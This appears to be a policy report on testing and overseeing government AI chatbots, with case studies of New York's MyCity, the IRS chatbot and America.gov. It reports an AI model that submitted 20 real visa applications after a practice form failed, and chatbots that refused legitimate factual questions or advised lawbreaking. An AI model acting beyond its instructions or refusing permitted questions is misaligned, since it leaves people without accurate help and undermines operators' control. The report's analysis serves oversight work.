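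Agencies may also have to change models at short notice for political reasons. According to Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, all federal agencies were ordered in early 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Department of Defense. GSA has since expanded its agreement with Anthropic, but an office whose chatbot ran on Claude would have had to switch it off or replace the model without much testing. An agency can prepare by testing a second company's model in advance. Grading 600 of that model's answers takes 30 hours, and the agency has to repeat the work whenever the manual or the instructions change substantially.

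### Incident reports

M-25-21 does not require agencies to report a harmful answer as an incident. If the assistant revealed one claimant's medical details to another, ordinary data breach rules would apply. If it misstated an appeal deadline, the agency could correct the error without telling OMB, other agencies that use the same product, or the people who received the answer.

The reporting process that M-26-04 requires for violations of its two principles comes closest to filling this gap. An employee who notices a false deadline could use it, but the process is for "agency users", which may not include claimants. The memo also does not require the agency to share reports with other agencies.

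The federal government began building an incident reporting system in October 2026, but it is for the companies that develop advanced AI. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces the system to an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told developers to disclose incidents immediately. NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents.

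Those practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A wrong answer about appeals doesn't fit, because the assistant was answering a question as instructed. A benefits agency could still copy much of the procedure, including preserving evidence, keeping logs that nobody can alter undetected, finding the root cause and strengthening controls before restarting the system. The practices also cover near misses. For the assistant, a near miss might occur when it gives a claimant the wrong deadline but the claimant happens to phone in time. Recording such calls would give the agency more cases to learn from than actual losses would.

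Hoefer warns that candid reports are also useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors, because they show what an organization knew and when. An agency's lawyers may therefore prefer short reports. The legal risk is real, but an agency that records nothing is likely to repeat its mistakes.

Reporting deadlines are of limited help because they don't speed up the discovery of errors. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected this in late September and notified the department in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone knew about the error. An earlier draft of GSA's contract clause called for notice of incidents within 72 hours, according to PubKGroup. A deadline that starts when someone discovers an error would help little if an error in the benefits assistant went unnoticed for a year.

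### Keeping the evidence

An investigation also depends on whether anyone kept the logs. On August 21, 2026, the National Archives (NARA) sent agencies guidance on which AI materials are federal records. Agencies may destroy federal records only under an approved schedule. Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a record, and material on a vendor's platform is not necessarily a record unless the agency downloads or otherwise captures it and uses it for official purposes. An agency could therefore conclude that its vendor may delete claimants' conversations after 30 days.

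That would be a questionable reading for a public chatbot, because all five common uses that NARA lists involve an employee asking an AI tool for help, not a member of the public getting an answer from the agency. The factors in the guidance also weigh against that reading for the benefits assistant. The agency uses it to conduct official business, shares its answers with others and may control the material through its contract. The guidance also says that agencies' records policies must protect the rights of people affected by agency actions. But each agency decides for itself, and it can ask NARA for advice on a particular case.

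The retention period also matters. A record is "transitory" only if the agency needs it for less than 180 days and does not need it to meet financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy such a record once it no longer needs it. Suppose a claimant gets a wrong answer in March, misses her deadline in May and learns of the mistake in November. If the agency deleted the conversation in September, she could not prove what the assistant told her. Conversations about benefits and appeals can affect people's legal rights, so an agency should hesitate to classify them as transitory.

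Existing schedules cover records of testing, audits and evaluations. They also cover some user logs, but only after the agency has brought them into its own system and used them in its business. Unmodified commercial software is not a record, so nobody has to preserve the model that gave an answer, and the log may be the only evidence left.

The agency should therefore have its vendor deliver the logs every week, with the model version, the hidden instructions and the manual passages behind each answer. A year of logs would take up only about 20 gigabytes, so privacy is a better reason than storage cost to limit how long the agency keeps them. The logs contain claimants' medical and financial details, and NARA's guidance doesn't cover privacy. The agency could restrict access to a few employees and delete each conversation once the time for appeals and late appeals has passed.

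## Public chatbots that gave wrong or harmful answers

Reporters and auditors have documented failures in three public chatbots after launch. New York City's MyCity chatbot and the federal America.gov assistant use generative AI. The IRS's chatbot for people who owe tax gives only replies that staff wrote in advance, but it is a useful comparison because inspectors counted its failures. Outsiders found the problems in all three by asking fairly simple questions, which the operators could have done themselves in a few days.

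### MyCity's advice to break the law

New York City launched its chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, in the fall of 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The Mayor's Office announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, called it a pilot that would give access to "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

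On March 29, 2024, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that New York City's AI chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. The chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal in the city, apart from rare exceptions for landlords. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported further false answers about firing workers.

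New York City Mayor Eric Adams kept the city's chatbot online and promised to fix it. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the city added a notice telling visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter later asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The notice was on the web page but apparently not in the chatbot's instructions.

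Officials had seemed to understand the danger. At a panel that same month, the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit, and said government must not lose people's trust "even one time". The city ran some kind of test in 2023, but the only record it gave auditors two years later was a one-page summary. The auditors could not tell from it whether anyone had checked the answers for accuracy.

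City policy also required testing before the launch of any public-facing application. The standards that the auditors cite from it are mostly about speed. An ordinary page, for example, should respond in under three seconds on average. The chatbot took 12 to 16 seconds on its slower answers to questions about city services, and the auditors and the city disagreed about whether a more lenient limit applied. A wrong answer, such as telling a restaurant owner to keep the tips, could still meet the speed standards.

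### How often MyCity was wrong

The 2024 reports don't give a failure rate, because reporters published the answers that were wrong. Some of the errors were also intermittent. The chatbot wrongly answered The Markup's question about whether landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance, but answered correctly when Quartz asked. A city employee who tried that question once before launch might therefore have missed the error.

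Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, built a similar chatbot for a video lesson, and it correctly answered some of the questions MyCity had failed. In an interview with The Markup, republished by Nieman Lab, he said that the city's version seemed to be "almost never right" and that he doubted anyone had loaded the documents properly. "Almost never" is probably too harsh, since he was judging mainly from published failures. But his demonstration makes it hard to blame the technology of the time for errors on such basic questions. Soma also thought it almost impossible to make such a chatbot answer correctly every time.

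The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2025) on the MyCity system, published on December 30, gave better figures. The technology office, OTI, claimed accuracy of 95% to 99%. The auditors objected that OTI had divided by the number of prompts it recorded instead of the number of questions people asked. They recalculated the rate for August 2025 as 84.8% to 92.7%. Their figure may be too low, since this method appears to count every unrecorded question as a failure. OTI's is probably too high, partly because it leaves out answers that staff marked as having "room for improvement".

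The chatbot received about 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, a rate of about 13,000 a year. Even at OTI's lowest error rate, about 660 answers a year would be inaccurate, and at the auditors' lowest, about 2,000 would be. If 5% of answers were wrong, a test of 45 random questions would have had a 90% chance of producing at least one wrong answer.

OTI and the auditors also disagreed about how many users were unhappy. OTI reported negative feedback on about 2.25% of all responses, while the auditors reported 71%. Both figures seem to come from the same 50 complaints, which OTI divided by all 2,200 questions and the auditors divided by the 70 people who had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The auditors are right that users who gave no rating were not necessarily satisfied. But people who rate a chatbot are often annoyed with it, so neither percentage is much use as a measure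 of accuracy.

The auditors learned more by questioning the chatbot themselves. When they asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line, it replied that its knowledge was limited to city government topics, although trash collection is one. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. The chatbot could not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered fully when they wrote "5 year old kid". Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" also changed the results. The auditors pointed out that this sensitivity to wording could be hardest on people with learning disabilities or limited English.

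Some of these refusals may have been a side effect of the earlier repairs. After the 2024 reports, the city appeared to restrict the subjects the chatbot would discuss, which is a quick way to prevent illegal advice but can easily block legitimate questions too. Of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, OTI's own review found that it had failed to answer 23, including five about childcare services. The audit doesn't explain how OTI chose the 48 questions, so the result is not an overall failure rate, but it is a good reason to retest questions the system used to get right.

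OTI rejected the recommendation to red-team the chatbot. In its reply, which the New York City Comptroller (2025) printed in full, OTI said that it already did so, that staff reviewed answers every week, and that the auditors were relying on "isolated examples without proportional context". The complaint about proportion is fair, because a handful of bad answers can't establish a rate. But the auditors' examples also showed that the chatbot gave different answers to the same question. The weekly review could easily miss this, because a reviewer who sees one answer to each question in a log won't notice that the next person who asks gets a different one. According to the auditors, OTI's August report recorded no inconsistent answers, though elsewhere they list inconsistency among the problems in OTI's summer reports.

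The city also did not need red-teaming to find the worst errors. An employee who knew labor and housing law could have written answer keys for 100 plain questions, at ten minutes each, and graded the chatbot's answers. This would have taken about 22 hours in total and cost roughly $1,100 at $50 an hour. The grader would have needed to know the law because the chatbot cited the city's own payroll information to support its advice about tips, which would have made the answer look well sourced to anyone else.

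In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building the chatbot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000 and that the city had taken it down by February 4.

A federal agency could probably launch the same chatbot today without testing it, because the chatbot gave only general information and so would not be high-impact AI under the narrow reading of M-25-21. San José's reviewers could have approved it without seeing any of its answers. California's clause on performance, accuracy and relevance is the rule most likely to have exposed the errors, even with a test of only 20 questions, as long as some were about tips, wages and vouchers.

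### The IRS chatbot

The IRS introduced an automated chatbot in December 2021 for taxpayers who owe money or have not filed a return. It offers a menu of topics, and the English version also accepts typed questions. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) tried it in March 2025 and published the results on June 15, 2026, in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications*.

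The inspectors followed 206 routes through the menus and identified 29 responses, or 14%, that could be improved. Some contained broken links, and one offered a form without explaining how to complete it. The search box performed much worse, failing to recognize or adequately respond to 44 (83%) of the 53 terms that the inspectors typed in. The chatbot didn't recognize "Debit Card", and it returned lines of programming code for some terms.

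The inspectors chose the terms, and nobody knows how often taxpayers type each one, so these are not failure rates in the sense used for the benefits assistant. But a person who tried three of the 53 terms at random would have had a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. The examples in the report are mostly unhelpful replies rather than false ones. A taxpayer who gets a page of code knows that something has gone wrong and can telephone, but a business owner who gets fluent bad advice probably won't realize it is wrong.

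A chatbot with fixed replies is much easier to test than a generative one. One employee could follow all 206 routes, at five minutes each, in about 17 hours, and each route would give the same reply the next day unless someone had changed it or a link had broken. A generative chatbot would almost certainly have interpreted "debit card" correctly, but no employee could read every reply it might give. An agency that replaces a fixed-reply chatbot with a generative one will have fewer failures, but they will be harder to notice.

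The IRS had not assessed whether the chatbot or its live chat service, in which employees type the replies, was accurate or effective. It had no performance measures for either, although officials credited the chatbot with reducing telephone calls. Its data included a report of one employee handling 603 live chats at once on a system that allowed three. The chatbot ended conversations with a two-question survey and thanked people for feedback that would "help improve our service", but IRS officials told the inspectors that they did not collect or review the responses.

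M-25-21 would probably not have required a test here, since the memo excludes software that only follows rules people have written. But according to TIGTA, the Taxpayer First Act of 2019 required the IRS to develop measures and benchmarks for its chat services, and OMB's customer service rules required it to gather feedback and act on it. The IRS had done neither properly. It might also have failed to carry out a new testing requirement properly unless somebody outside the chatbot team checked the results.

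IRS management agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and said it had already acted on four. It reported repairing the broken links and the list of recognized words, and asking its vendor to add a search box to the Spanish version and a comment field to the survey. Some of its other replies were less definite. For example, TIGTA recommended setting standards for judging the service, and management promised to evaluate its data "to identify potential performance measures". The inspectors first reported the chatbot's faults in June 2025, and TIGTA (2026) still listed the recommendation on standards as open in late June 2026.

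The inspectors did not test the same office's telephone voice bots, including one that lets taxpayers set up payment plans. A mistake there might do more harm than a broken link.

IRS employees also make mistakes. Cohn (2026), in *IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers provided wrong answers*, reported that walk-in staff gave incorrect advice about tax law in nearly half of inspectors' visits, which were part of a review of the 2025 filing season. The title of the underlying report, TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026), describes the testing as limited, so the figure should be read with caution. An agency would still benefit from asking its staff and its chatbot the same questions.

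### Pilots that lasted for years

New York and the IRS both kept a service in a trial stage for longer than a trial needs. The city still labeled its chatbot a beta test when the chatbot closed more than two years after launch, and OTI had told the auditors that it had no plans to change the label. The IRS ran live chat as a pilot from November 2017 to June 2025. Managers read one chat per employee each month but did not count the results in performance appraisals, saying this was because live chat was a pilot.

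An agency is supposed to check a chatbot most carefully during a trial. The exemption for limited pilots in M-25-21 should not cover a chatbot open to a whole city for two years, and an agency could prevent that by writing an end date into the certification.

### America.gov's changing answers

President Trump launched America.gov on September 29, 2026, as a simpler way to find federal information. Its chatbot runs on Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company, and draws on official government sources. Reporters immediately asked it about subjects on which the president disputes the official record.

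The America.gov chatbot's first answers were accurate and fairly cautious. It told the Associated Press that federal sources did not show widespread fraud changing the result of the 2020 election, that the 22nd Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that human greenhouse gas emissions have caused most recent warming (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). Before Trump had finished speaking at the launch event, the chatbot began replying that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether he had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

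The next day, the answers varied from person to person. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, asked that question at about 9:15 a.m. and was told that the chatbot did not provide "political commentary, including election results". A colleague in New Jersey also got refusals, while one in Arkansas was told that Joe Biden had won with 306 electoral votes. Another reporter, in Florida, found that asking what federal sources say about the result could produce a different response from asking who won. By late afternoon, Lotz was getting direct answers again. On October 1, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the chatbot was avoiding some questions about past elections but still contradicting the president on other matters.

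The headline on Weissert's article attributes the refusals to the White House. The timing makes that plausible, but the chatbot's answers alone can't prove it. The White House told Axios only that the site "will continue to be updated" to give Americans accurate and reliable federal information. GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about its guardrails, the instructions and filters that limit what a chatbot will discuss.

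David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at OPM, gave several innocent explanations. A question about an election may be so close to the model's threshold for "too political" that chance decides whether it answers. Gemini and Grok may treat the question differently, and America.gov can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours, so some people may have seen old replies. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the guardrails might also be aligning the answers with what the president or his party wants.

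Chance could explain why two people got different answers on the same morning, but it is a weaker explanation for why refusals appeared during the launch event and spread to several subjects. A change in the instructions, followed by some random variation and some stored answers, would fit the whole sequence. The motive would still be unclear. Someone may have wanted to spare the president embarrassment, or just to keep a site about passports and benefits out of arguments.

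The first answers appear to comply with M-26-04's truth-seeking principle, because who won an election is a factual question. The refusals are harder to judge. A refusal contains no false statement, and an agency may reasonably limit its chatbot to government services. But the official result of a presidential election is federal information, so calling it "political commentary" is hard to reconcile with the principle.

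Neutrality depends on how the chatbot applies a restriction. Refusing to discuss any election would be neutral, though not very helpful, while blocking only the facts this president dislikes would favor one side, even if everything the chatbot said were true. An outsider could check by asking matched questions about presidents of both parties, 20 times each, and comparing the refusals. However, M-26-04 mainly covers what agencies buy from vendors, so if government staff wrote the instruction to refuse, the vendor's documents might not mention it.

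Neither the White House statement nor the chatbot's replies describe any testing before the launch. M-25-21 probably didn't require testing, because this version of the chatbot only gives information. A sensible test would have included questions about the 2020 election, since reporters asked about it early on. The team may well have tried the question once and been satisfied with the answer. If the chatbot refused to answer one time in five, asking ten times would have had an 89% chance of producing at least one refusal.

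The rules may apply differently to the next version. Lotz reports that it is due in early 2027 and will let people complete applications and renewals, including Medicare enrollment. Those tasks are much closer to the benefits category that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact, though officials could still argue that a tool that helps with a form isn't a principal basis for any decision. If the assistant refuses to help someone with a Medicare form one day and helps the next, that person could miss an enrollment period.

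### How common the failures were

The table lists the failures roughly from most to least frequent, as far as the evidence allows. The position of MyCity's illegal advice is a guess, because nobody measured how often the chatbot gave it.

| Failure | How common it was | Who found it | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS chatbot fails to handle a typed term | 44 of 53 terms | Inspectors, after more than three years | Typing in three terms |
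| America.gov refuses a question it answers for others | Several cases among a few reporters | Reporters, within a day | Asking the same question ten times |
| IRS chatbot gives a poor reply to a menu choice | 29 responses in 206 routes | Inspectors, after more than three years | Following every route |
| MyCity gives an inaccurate answer or none | 5% or less by the city's count, 7% to 15% by the auditors' | City staff and auditors | About 45 random questions |
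| MyCity advises a business to break the law | Unknown overall, but repeated on several basic subjects | Reporters, after about six months | 100 questions graded by someone who knows the law |

None of these is known to be a rare harmful output, and all but the last are clearly too common to be one. Reporters and auditors are very unlikely to find a rare error, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that public chatbots seldom make them. A reporter who asks 50 questions has a 0.5% chance of seeing an error that occurs at random in 1 of 10,000 answers. Inspectors who made 259 checks, as TIGTA did, would have a less than 3% chance. Reporters and auditors have a better chance if they guess the right subject, as The Markup did with tips and vouchers, but they can't guess every subject.

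The number of people misled also depends on traffic. At 13,000 questions a year, an error of that kind would have misled about three people during MyCity's existence. A national service like America.gov could receive far more questions and mislead many more people at the same rate, but they would be scattered across the country, and each would see only one wrong answer, which would look like any other answer.
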